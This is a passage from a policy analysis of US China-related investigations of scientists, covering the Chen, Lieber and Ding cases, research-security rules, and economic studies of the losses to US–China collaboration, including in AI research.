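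Prosecutors said Chen had applied for the grant in 2017 without mentioning several roles connected with the Chinese government, including advisory posts and work reviewing research proposals. They also said he and his group had received about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, replied publicly that MIT itself had signed the agreement with the university and that the money supported a joint centre rather than being paid to Chen.

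Andrew Lelling, then the US attorney for Massachusetts, told reporters that the allegations were "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". The charges did not depend on Chen's loyalty, since loyalty to China is neither necessary nor sufficient for grant fraud. Lelling's remark is a plain example of political suspicion because he treated foreign posts and funding as evidence of a citizen's allegiance.

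MIT put Chen on paid leave and covered his legal costs, and more than a hundred of his colleagues signed a letter in his defence. The grant case collapsed after Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the 2017 application had not required Chen to list the posts, and that the department would have funded him even if he had. The omissions were therefore neither clearly false nor material. On 20 January 2022, 371 days after the arrest, the government dropped every charge. The new US attorney, Rachael Rollins, said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof.

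The case ended over the simple question of what a government form required. Prosecutors could have settled it with the Energy Department before they sent agents to Chen's house.

### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, the most prominent academic convicted under the China Initiative, was not of Chinese descent. He chaired Harvard's chemistry department and had received more than $15 million in grants from NIH and the Defense Department. In 2011 he agreed to become a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology, and he later signed a contract under the Thousand Talents programme, which the Chinese government used to recruit researchers from abroad. The contract promised him up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan.

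When Defense Department investigators asked Lieber directly about Thousand Talents in April 2018, he said that nobody had ever asked him to join. He also misled Harvard about his work in Wuhan, and Harvard passed the false account on to NIH in January 2019. After his arrest in January 2020, he told FBI agents on video that he had brought tens of thousands of dollars in cash home from Wuhan and had not declared it for tax. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts, which covered false statements, false tax returns and failure to report a Chinese bank account. In April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

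The evidence against Lieber was much stronger than the evidence against Chen because it included a signed contract, hidden income and false answers to direct questions. But prosecutors did not accuse him of passing secrets to China. In 2025 he became a professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. One can see this as proof that the investigators were right to worry about him or, as with Qian Xuesen, as a result of what they did to his career.

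### The case for scrutiny

Defenders of the investigations can accept most of this record and still argue that scrutiny was necessary. The threat was real. FBI Director Christopher Wray said in February 2020 that the bureau had about 1,000 open investigations into attempted theft of American technology, nearly all linked to China. Open investigations don't prove theft, but there have also been convictions. Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from a research company near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department, he transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them on technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors also said that he had applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes.

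A US Senate subcommittee staff report, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019), found that some of those programmes' contracts required scientists to keep the terms secret, recruit colleagues or give a Chinese institution rights to their work. One participant took some 30,000 electronic files from an American national laboratory before leaving for China. Most university research is unclassified and has no guards or security clearances to protect it, so funders rely on scientists to declare their conflicts of interest. If a scientist hides such a contract, the funder cannot judge the risk. By this reasoning, failure to disclose is serious even without evidence of theft.

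A Chinese scientist may also be unable to refuse a request from her own government. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. If she has family in China, the government could also pressure her through them, without relying on any law. In December 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, asked about a Chinese businesswoman, said that any Chinese national must "share information with Chinese intelligence services" (Stanciuc 2026, *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*).

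Ratcliffe's version is broader than the text of Article 7, which creates a duty to help rather than a standing order to report. Scholars of Chinese law disagree about how much the article adds to older powers. The law also can't explain suspicion of Chen, who was an American citizen. The possibility of coercion is still a sound reason to limit what an honest Chinese colleague can see, since she may be unable to protect a secret even if she wants to, but it does little to justify concluding that she is a spy.

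Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the People's Liberation Army had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007. Some had concealed where they worked, and an American who meets such a person at a conference may have no way to find out. But the Chinese military can read published papers without any collaboration, so collaborating adds risk mostly by giving access to things the papers don't provide, such as unpublished data, computer access and practical skill.

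Former officials sometimes add that convictions understate the amount of espionage. Proving espionage in open court can expose an informant or a secret method of surveillance, so prosecutors may charge a suspected spy with tax or grant offences instead. This surely happens in some cases, but outsiders cannot tell them from cases like Hu's, in which agents suspected espionage, found none and charged him over his paperwork.

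### Why the programme ended and what replaced it

Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. He said the threat from the Chinese government was real and that he had found no sign of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute. But he said grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department held people with Chinese ties to a different standard. Civil rights groups and scientists had told him that the programme was discouraging research. Lelling, who had brought the cases against both Chen and Lieber, had written two months earlier that the initiative had lost its focus.

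The department made its work on China part of a broader strategy against hostile states, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Olsen's division took a larger role in supervising academic cases. Prosecutors would consider the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material and whether the case had a real connection to national or economic security. They could leave lesser cases to the funding agencies or the civil courts.

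The rules for scientists come mainly from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, or NSPM-33. President Trump signed it on 14 January 2021, the day FBI agents arrested Chen, and the Biden administration wrote the detailed guidance. The guidance told agencies to use common disclosure forms, give scientists a way to correct mistakes, and consider intent and harm when setting penalties. The forms now ask about foreign appointments, even unpaid ones. Universities and other institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls.

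Clearer forms make scientists less likely to accidentally leave out the kind of information Chen was accused of omitting. They also make deliberate omissions easier to prosecute, because a scientist can no longer claim not to have been asked.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went further by barring people who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federally funded research. The definition covers programmes linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that reward scientists for things such as transferring intellectual property without permission, or that stop them from disclosing their role. The act generally protects open scientific exchange, including conference talks and publications, but the protection can lapse if an institution on a US government watch list organises or pays for the activity. An American researcher invited to speak in Beijing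 therefore needs to know who is paying for the meeting as well as what she may talk about.

In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to recreate the China Initiative, but the Senate did not. Supporters then added a provision to revive it to a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year. Lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations objected, according to Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*.

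Investigations may have increased even without the China Initiative. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, said on a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state inquiries into people with links to China. He described clients whose homes had been searched or who had been stopped at the border, most of whom had not been indicted (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Clay Zhu, a lawyer on the same panel, thought the authorities had shifted from criminal cases to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. If he is right, future counts of prosecutions will miss much of the pressure on researchers. Both men see the people who need lawyers, and neither gave figures for the size of the increase.

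Some recent criminal cases rest on admitted conduct. Border officers detained Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, at a Chicago airport in November 2025. The government accused him of smuggling samples of E. coli bacteria and concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported, Samson reports. Smuggling the samples was an offence regardless of his party membership. At a congressional hearing that June, the Democratic congressman Greg Stanton complained that the administration had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence. Losing that expertise may make it harder for the government to tell real agents from scientists who have worked for Chinese employers.

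### Linwei Ding

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

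In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the technology for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the espionage charges, unlike the theft charges, depended on whether Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

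Prosecutors had pointed out that Ding quoted Beijing's AI policies to investors. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing in his application of helping China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. Chhabria did not think this was enough. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that there was no indication at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand the secrets to an official.

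The theft is established unless Ding's appeal succeeds, but the claim that he stole for Beijing failed in court. His case supports the argument for guarding AI secrets, and it also shows the danger of treating patriotic language in a funding application as proof of spying. In October 2026, while his appeal was pending, the US government imposed sanctions on his company, on the investment firm MiraclePlus and on three related entities under a law against trade-secret theft. The government accuses the investors of taking part in or supporting the theft, which goes beyond what the jury decided about Ding.

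### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

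The advisory is an accusation by government agencies, and no court has tested it. People who accept that Chinese companies distilled American models disagree about how much the companies gained. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

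The agencies accused companies, not individual scientists. The advisory could still cause trouble for safety researchers, because an evaluation, like distillation, involves sending a model thousands of questions and saving the answers. An American company that sees such traffic from a university in Shanghai may not know whether the user is testing the model or copying it. The company could ask the university to register the test in advance, which would restrict access without judging anyone's loyalty.

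### The Huang affair

Nvidia, an American company, makes the chips that train many of the world's leading AI models. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned of a close relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. (They are not related.) The newspaper said the agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that China denied trying to entrap him.

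He resigned on 12 November over suspicion about China and allegations of affairs with at least two employees. President Trump pushed for his return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, found that the Justice Department had not formally investigated him before then. Attorney General Todd Blanche relied on existing inquiries into two Nvidia customers suspected of smuggling chips to China. Those inquiries had produced no evidence that Huang was acting for China or had knowingly transferred sensitive technology. Steve Cash, a former CIA officer, called the lack of a formal investigation "alarming".

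Jensen Huang has since acknowledged the affair to Congress. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the US government had never warned him about her (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the same hearing, he accepted that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

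Reuters could not confirm the central allegation, that Alice Huang had links to Chinese intelligence, and nobody has announced charges against her. On 6 December CBS News reported that the FBI was examining whether she should have registered as an agent of a foreign government. A separate investigation concerns possible breaches of export controls by Megaspeed and other companies. Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *FBI investigating Alice Huang for foreign agent violations* (2026), though the total does not show where the chips went. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped any to China.

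Huang knew a great deal that a foreign government would want, so intelligence officers would have reason to look into a relationship like this one whatever the woman's nationality. Still, the contrast with Chen is uncomfortable. The president helped restore Huang to his job within two weeks, before anyone had formally investigated him, while Chen waited more than a year for prosecutors to establish what a grant form had asked.

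### Did any case come from safety work?

None of these AI cases began with a joint safety project. Ding took data-centre designs, the distillation advisory concerns commercial copying, and the inquiries around Nvidia concern chips and an alleged agent. The known academic cases under the China Initiative were mostly in fields such as chemistry, engineering and medicine, and none appears to have arisen from AI safety research. This is only mild evidence that safety exchanges have not been a major route for theft, because few people in either country worked on AI safety before 2022 and most investigations never become public.

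The case closest to AI safety may be that of Xiaofeng Wang, a computer scientist at Indiana University who worked on security and privacy, including the security of AI systems. On 28 March 2025 FBI agents searched his homes, and the university dismissed him the same day. WIRED reported that the university had earlier questioned him about undisclosed research funding from China. Neither the FBI nor the university gave a public explanation at the time, and his lawyer said he knew of no charges. Colleagues who wanted to avoid the same trouble could not tell whether the problem was a missing form, something more serious or simply taking a grant from China.

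## How much collaboration and research did the investigations cost?

By the best-known estimate, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published only about 2 percent less because of the investigations, but citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. Other economists have found losses among scientists in China, and that some students decided not to study in the United States. In all these estimates, the effects of the investigations are hard to separate from those of a trade war and changes in Chinese research policy, which began at around the same time, and of the pandemic that soon followed.

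### Measuring what didn't happen

The main studies use difference-in-differences, which economists also used to study the Hollywood blacklist. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American biologists with Chinese co-authors published 6 papers a year before 2018 and 5.7 afterwards, while those with French co-authors went from 4 to 4.2. The first group's output fell by 0.3 and the second's rose by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the investigations is a loss of 0.5 papers a year.

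Simpler comparisons would mislead. Comparing the China-linked biologists only with their own earlier record shows a loss of just 0.3, because it ignores the growth they would probably have had without the investigations. Comparing the two groups only after 2018 makes Chinese ties look like an advantage, because the biologists with those ties still published more.

As in the blacklist study, the estimate depends on how the two groups would have fared without the investigations, which nobody can observe. Economists therefore check whether the groups followed parallel trends in earlier years, and look for anything else that could have hurt one group more than the other after 2018.

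### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of the NIH investigations. It compared 35,140 established life scientists in the United States who had co-authors at Chinese institutions between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors in those years but none in China up to 2018. It followed both groups' publications from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year the investigations could have had an effect.

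The China-linked scientists' output in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, fell by 2.1 percent relative to the other group. They had been publishing an average of 5.9 PubMed papers a year, so the drop was roughly one paper per scientist every eight years. Citations to those papers fell by 10.1 percent. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had got worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite it.

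The unadjusted gap in citations was 19 percent. Adjusting for the China-linked scientists' stronger earlier records and the higher proportion of Asian scientists among them reduced the gap by about half. An adjustment this large calls for some caution, because the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. But the groups' citations had moved in parallel before 2019, and several other statistical methods gave similar results.

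The estimate has also grown. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary of the study's first version by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives a 7.1 percent fall in citations using data up to 2020. The higher figure came after the economists updated the data and added 2021. The damage may have deepened as old joint projects ended without new ones to replace them, but the pandemic may also have affected the 2021 data.

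The working-paper version of *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) broke the losses down by type of partner. Citations to papers with Chinese co-authors fell by more than a third relative to the comparison group, while citations to papers written within the United States fell by 3 percent. The first figure is probably too high. By definition, the comparison group had no Chinese co-authors before 2019, so its number of joint papers could only rise. Some of the China-linked scientists' partnerships would also have ended anyway.

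The team also interviewed 12 scientists, most of them senior. NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their lab. Others had never been under investigation but felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, because any mistake in reporting a foreign tie might bring intense scrutiny. Several depended on equipment in China or found their best students through colleagues there. The few who had noticed little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

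### Chinese scientists with American co-authors

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the Chinese side of these partnerships, comparing 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. The study covered the natural sciences from 2013 to 2021. It treated all the American restrictions of 2018 as one event, so its results don't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH investigations.

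The researchers with American ties published almost as many papers as before, but citations to their work fell by 6 percent. The number of papers they published in the most-cited 5 percent of journals fell by 9 percent. They replaced the American co-authors with researchers in other countries, but their co-authors were on average less cited than before.

Chinese scientists' losses depended on the role their American partners had played. In most laboratory sciences, a paper's last author is usually the head of the laboratory. Chinese researchers who had mainly worked under American last authors published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American partners were usually middle authors, typically in supporting roles, saw little change.

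*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, gave the fall in citations as 13 percent in the abstract but about 6 percent in the results. The 13 percent figure has been superseded. A statistical test in the draft also found that the two groups' citations had not moved in parallel before the restrictions, whereas their numbers of top-journal papers had. The fall in top-journal papers is therefore the safer result, although it is less precise.

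The 2025 version also estimates that China as a whole lost about 20 percent of its top-journal papers, or about 12,000 in 2021. This assumes that losing American partners hurt every Chinese scientist proportionally as much as it hurt the heavily dependent ones in the sample. A similar calculation in the 2024 draft gave about 6 percent, so neither figure is very reliable.

### Students and scientists of Chinese descent

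In the working paper *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024, revised May 2025), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues measured the effect of US–China tensions more broadly. They collected the online CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, relative to other students. Since 24 percent of all the students enrolled there, this is a drop of about 15 percent. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Among ethnically Chinese students from the best universities, the drop was 5.7 points.

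Ethnically Chinese graduates who studied in the United States became slightly less likely to stay. The share whose first job was in the country fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other graduates, from around 85 percent.

Flynn and colleagues also matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers already working in the United States with 228,139 others who had similar records. The Chinese group's output fell by 8 percent relative to the others, and its members were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. The economists estimate that this amounts to about 92,000 lost papers, but they count a paper once for each author, so the true number is lower. Researchers in China who had drawn heavily on American work showed no clear decline up to 2019.

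Some established scientists left the United States. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues used the affiliations on papers to trace scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers there and then moved abroad. They counted 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to China rose from about half to two-thirds over that period.

Departures rose faster after 2018, but they had already been rising for years, while Chinese universities were offering better jobs and the number of Chinese scientists in America was growing. The count of departures has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of these trends from the effect of fear. Jia and colleagues used a comparison group and found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors became relatively more likely to leave after 2018. Too few moved to explain the fall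 in citations.

The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, using the 2024 draft for Aghion and colleagues. The intervals account for chance variation but not for the possibility that the groups would have diverged even without the investigations.

| Study | Group affected | Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | Papers | −2% | −1% to −3% |
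| | | Citations | −10% | −8% to −12% |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Citations | −6% | −4% to −8% |
| | | Top-journal papers | −9% | −2% to −15% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Enrolment in the US | −15% | −8% to −21% |
| | Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities | First job in the US | −4% | −2% to −6% |
| | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Papers | −8% | −6% to −10% |
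| | Researchers in China who relied on US work | Papers | −2% | −6% to +1% |

### What scientists said

Xie and colleagues also reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which the Asian American Scholar Forum ran between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who answered, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, though 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

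These percentages probably don't represent all Chinese American scientists. The forum had campaigned against the China Initiative, and scientists worried about it had more reason to respond, though very frightened ones might have avoided the survey. The survey also took place when the case against Gang Chen was in the news. The small fall in the share of graduates who stayed suggests that thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving.

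Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading American universities in 2021 for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Their report, *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, also covers scientists who were not of Chinese descent, which allows a comparison. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 percent of the others. Self-selection could explain part of that gap, but it could explain all of it only if it worked very differently in the two groups.

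In Lee and Li's survey, 16 percent of the scientists who had done research involving China in the previous three years said they had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. According to Aghion and colleagues, about 61 percent of these gave the China Initiative as a reason, or about one in ten of all those who had worked with China.

### Why a few cases can deter many people

Few academics faced charges under the China Initiative. To see how so few cases could change the behaviour of thousands of scientists, consider one who is deciding whether to start a joint project. She will go ahead only if

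B > p × C + a

where B is the benefit of the project, p is the chance of an investigation as she sees it, C is what an investigation would cost her, and a is the cost of the extra paperwork.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher in the United States values a paper with a laboratory in Nanjing at 10 weeks of work. The paperwork would take 3 weeks, and an investigation would take 500, or nearly ten years of her career. If she thinks the chance of an investigation is 0.5 percent, she expects to lose 2.5 weeks to that risk and 3 to paperwork, or 5.5 in total, so she goes ahead. Then the FBI arrests somebody she knows, and she raises her estimate to 2 percent. Her expected loss is now 10 weeks plus 3, which is more than the paper is worth to her, so she drops it. Any chance above 1.4 percent would stop her.

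If a hundred scientists made the same calculation, two investigations could persuade all of them to give up their collaborative projects, including the 98 who were never contacted by an investigator. If rumour exaggerated the risk, fewer investigations could have the same effect.

The actual odds of being investigated were much higher for Asian scientists. About 200 of NIH's 246 cases concerned scientists who identified as Asian. Of the 35,140 China-linked scientists in Jia and colleagues' sample, 10,015 had Asian surnames. Dividing the cases by the number of scientists in each group gives odds of very roughly 1 in 50 for those with Asian surnames and 1 in 500 for the rest. The calculation is crude, because the 246 were not necessarily in the sample and a scientist who had disclosed everything faced a much lower risk. But it helps to explain why the interviewees who felt unaffected were not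 of Chinese heritage.

The formula also predicts that new partnerships will suffer more than old ones, because a scientist already knows an old partner's value and has often done the paperwork. Aghion and colleagues found that after 2018 the Chinese researchers in their sample became about 7 percent less likely to publish with a new American co-author, but more likely to publish with one they had worked with for over five years.

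Such a pattern could reflect a chilling effect, but it could also reflect the pandemic, which made it harder to meet new colleagues.

### Other explanations

The pandemic could account for some of the losses after 2019. China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, longer than most countries, so American scientists with Chinese partners probably had more trouble than those with partners in Europe. But the decline that Jia and colleagues measured began in 2019 and remained when they left out papers about COVID-19. It was largest in fields with a lot of NIH money or many Chinese partnerships. The study by Flynn and colleagues ends in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain any of its results.

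Visa limits are harder to rule out. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some sensitive fields, and in May 2020 President Trump barred many graduate students with ties to institutions that supported China's military-civil fusion policy. The 2020 order came too late to affect the students in the CV data, and earlier research cited by Flynn and colleagues found no rise in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants during the period they studied.

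They also obtained application records from two universities. After 2016, Chinese applications fell sharply relative to others at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Students apply to universities before they apply for visas, so visa refusals cannot have directly caused the drop. But this evidence covers only two universities, and some students may not have applied because they expected trouble getting a visa.

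More recent enrolment figures reflect all these causes. Chinese enrolment at American universities and colleges peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026) in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 in the 2024–25 academic year. The difference is much too large for investigations of scientists alone to explain.

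Chinese policy also changed in March 2020, when the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. Aghion and colleagues compared researchers who all worked in China, so the change should have affected both groups. It is a bigger problem for the American study, in which only one group had Chinese partners, but it came too late to explain the decline in 2019. Flynn and colleagues found no increase after 2016 in the number of Chinese students starting doctorates in China. There should have been one if better opportunities at home were keeping students away from the United States.

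Some scientists may have hidden their ties rather than ended them. If an American professor stops naming a Chinese funder or a second affiliation on her papers, a database will record a decline in collaboration even though the work continues. Jia and colleagues found that citations to papers crediting Chinese funding fell about 20 percent more among Asian scientists than among others, while total citations fell about equally in both groups. Either hiding ties or turning down Chinese grants could produce this result. Hiding ties would not reduce a scientist's total citations, because they include every paper, whatever funders or affiliations it names. Estimates of total output are therefore more trustworthy than counts of joint papers.

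Timing is the main weakness of the work on students and scientists of Chinese descent. Flynn and colleagues found that the declines began in 2016, two years before the investigations, and concluded that hostile rhetoric was frightening people before any formal policy did. A student who started a doctorate in the autumn of 2016 would normally have applied the previous winter, before Donald Trump had won his party's nomination, and most papers published in 2016 report research done earlier. Some of the fear may have come from older cases. In May 2015, for example, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and prosecutors dropped all charges against him that September. The declines may also have had a cause unrelated to suspicion.

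The size of the loss varied widely between fields, so an average across the life sciences is a poor guide to any particular field. Jia and colleagues calculated that US–China papers made up 18 percent of American output in materials engineering but only 2 percent in clinical sciences. For each additional 4 percentage points in that share, the estimated loss of citations was about 6 points larger. Researchers in public health and clinical sciences told the team they had felt much less pressure to end Chinese partnerships than chemists and biologists had.

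### Where the studies disagree

Economists disagree about how much the investigations harmed the research of scientists in China. Aghion and colleagues found a clear fall in the quality of their work, whereas Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in either the number of papers or the standing of the journals. The results may differ because Aghion's team studied people who had written papers with Americans, while Flynn's studied people who had often cited American papers, which anyone can still read after relations sour. Flynn's data also end two years earlier. A 2024 study by Moxin Li and Yang Wang, with a design close to Aghion's, found a considerably smaller loss.

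The evidence on American scientists is also mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite the life-science study in their introduction and write that American science suffered, but they conclude that US researchers with Chinese partners "do not appear to be affected". The difference may arise because their own data cover many fields in which NIH has little influence. If so, the 10 percent loss should not be applied to physicists or engineers.

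The results on ethnicity are the hardest to reconcile. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States lost about 8 percent of their output whether or not they had ties to China, which is their best evidence that fear spread beyond the likely targets. But Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Asian surnames and no Chinese co-authors gained about 9 percent in citations after 2018 relative to similar scientists without Asian surnames. Both findings can be true, because the second study counts Indian and Korean names as Asian and samples only established life scientists. Still, the difference makes it risky to describe an 8 percent loss as the general experience of Chinese American researchers.

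Scientists outside universities may have reacted differently. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which Flynn and colleagues cite, found that the tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies to work harder.

Three findings best withstand these objections. American life scientists with Chinese partners lost citations, and the loss began before the pandemic. Chinese researchers who had depended on American laboratory heads published less in top journals. Scientists formed fewer new partnerships while keeping many of the old ones. The evidence is much weaker for any national total of lost papers, or for the claim that the China Initiative, rather than the broader deterioration in US-China relations, caused the losses among students.

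### What continued, and whether the rest was a loss

Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers declined but continued. Aghion and colleagues, who divide the credit for each paper among its authors, found that American co-authors' share of Chinese scientific output fell from 3.5 percent in 2017 to 2.4 percent in 2021, while the European share was 2.4 percent in both years. The rate at which American teams cited Chinese research changed little relative to that of British teams. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that joint research on critical technologies has fallen since its peak in 2019, but that the United States is still China's largest research partner.

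ASPI treats the fall as a sign that research security is working. Economists' estimates can't refute this view because they measure lost papers, not prevented harm. In *Eyes Wide Open* (2021), Jeffrey Stoff and Glenn Tiffert found that American institutions had published with Chinese partners that belonged to the military or took part in mass surveillance. If some of those partnerships ended, the loss of papers may have been worth it. On this view, it is good news that Chinese scientists suffered most where Americans had led the work, because those projects probably transferred the most skill.

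The losses only partly support this argument. A policy aimed at dangerous partnerships should have most affected sensitive research and scientists who hid something. Jia and colleagues found losses at most of the universities they examined and in fields with no obvious connection to national security, and the losses were no larger at universities with publicly known investigations. Fear that spread well beyond the people under investigation could explain these findings, but so could factors other than the investigations.

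Studies disagree about which country lost more research. Aghion and colleagues think China probably lost more in total, because they counted 146,000 researchers in China who had American co-authors in 2018 and 99,000 in the United States who had Chinese ones. Flynn found clear losses in the United States and none in China by 2019. All of these estimates of research output end by 2021, before the Justice Department closed the China Initiative, so they cannot show whether scientists have since become less afraid.

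## Do these findings carry over to AI and AI safety research?

The findings from the life sciences carry over to AI only in part, and nobody appears to have measured how much suspicion has harmed AI safety research. International collaboration in AI seems to have weakened since about 2021, and more Chinese researchers now build their careers at home. Suspicion may not have caused the drop in collaboration, because China's own research has grown enormously and American agencies have less power over company engineers than over biologists funded by federal grants.

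### Joint papers in AI

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University.

Whether the yearly number of joint US–Chinese AI papers has fallen depends on the database. In 2021, joint papers across all of science fell by 5 percent, but ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3 percent. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reports a Stanford University count that fell that year from above 10,000 to about 9,660. Because the two AI counts moved in opposite directions, a change of a few percent in either is weak evidence of a trend.

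A study with later data points more clearly to a decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. The study describes trends over time and does not use a comparison group to test what caused them.

A falling share can also be misleading. ASPI, which studied 74 critical technologies including AI, measures the "intensity" of collaboration as

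I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

where C is the two countries' joint output and R₁ and R₂ are their total outputs. Suppose that each country produces 1,000 papers and 100 of them are joint, so the intensity is 0.10. If China's output then grows to 4,000 while nothing else changes, the intensity falls to 0.05. It has halved, although no scientist has given up a joint paper.

China's growth also matters in practice. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with international co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security policy were the main cause, we would expect a larger fall in engineering than in psychology.

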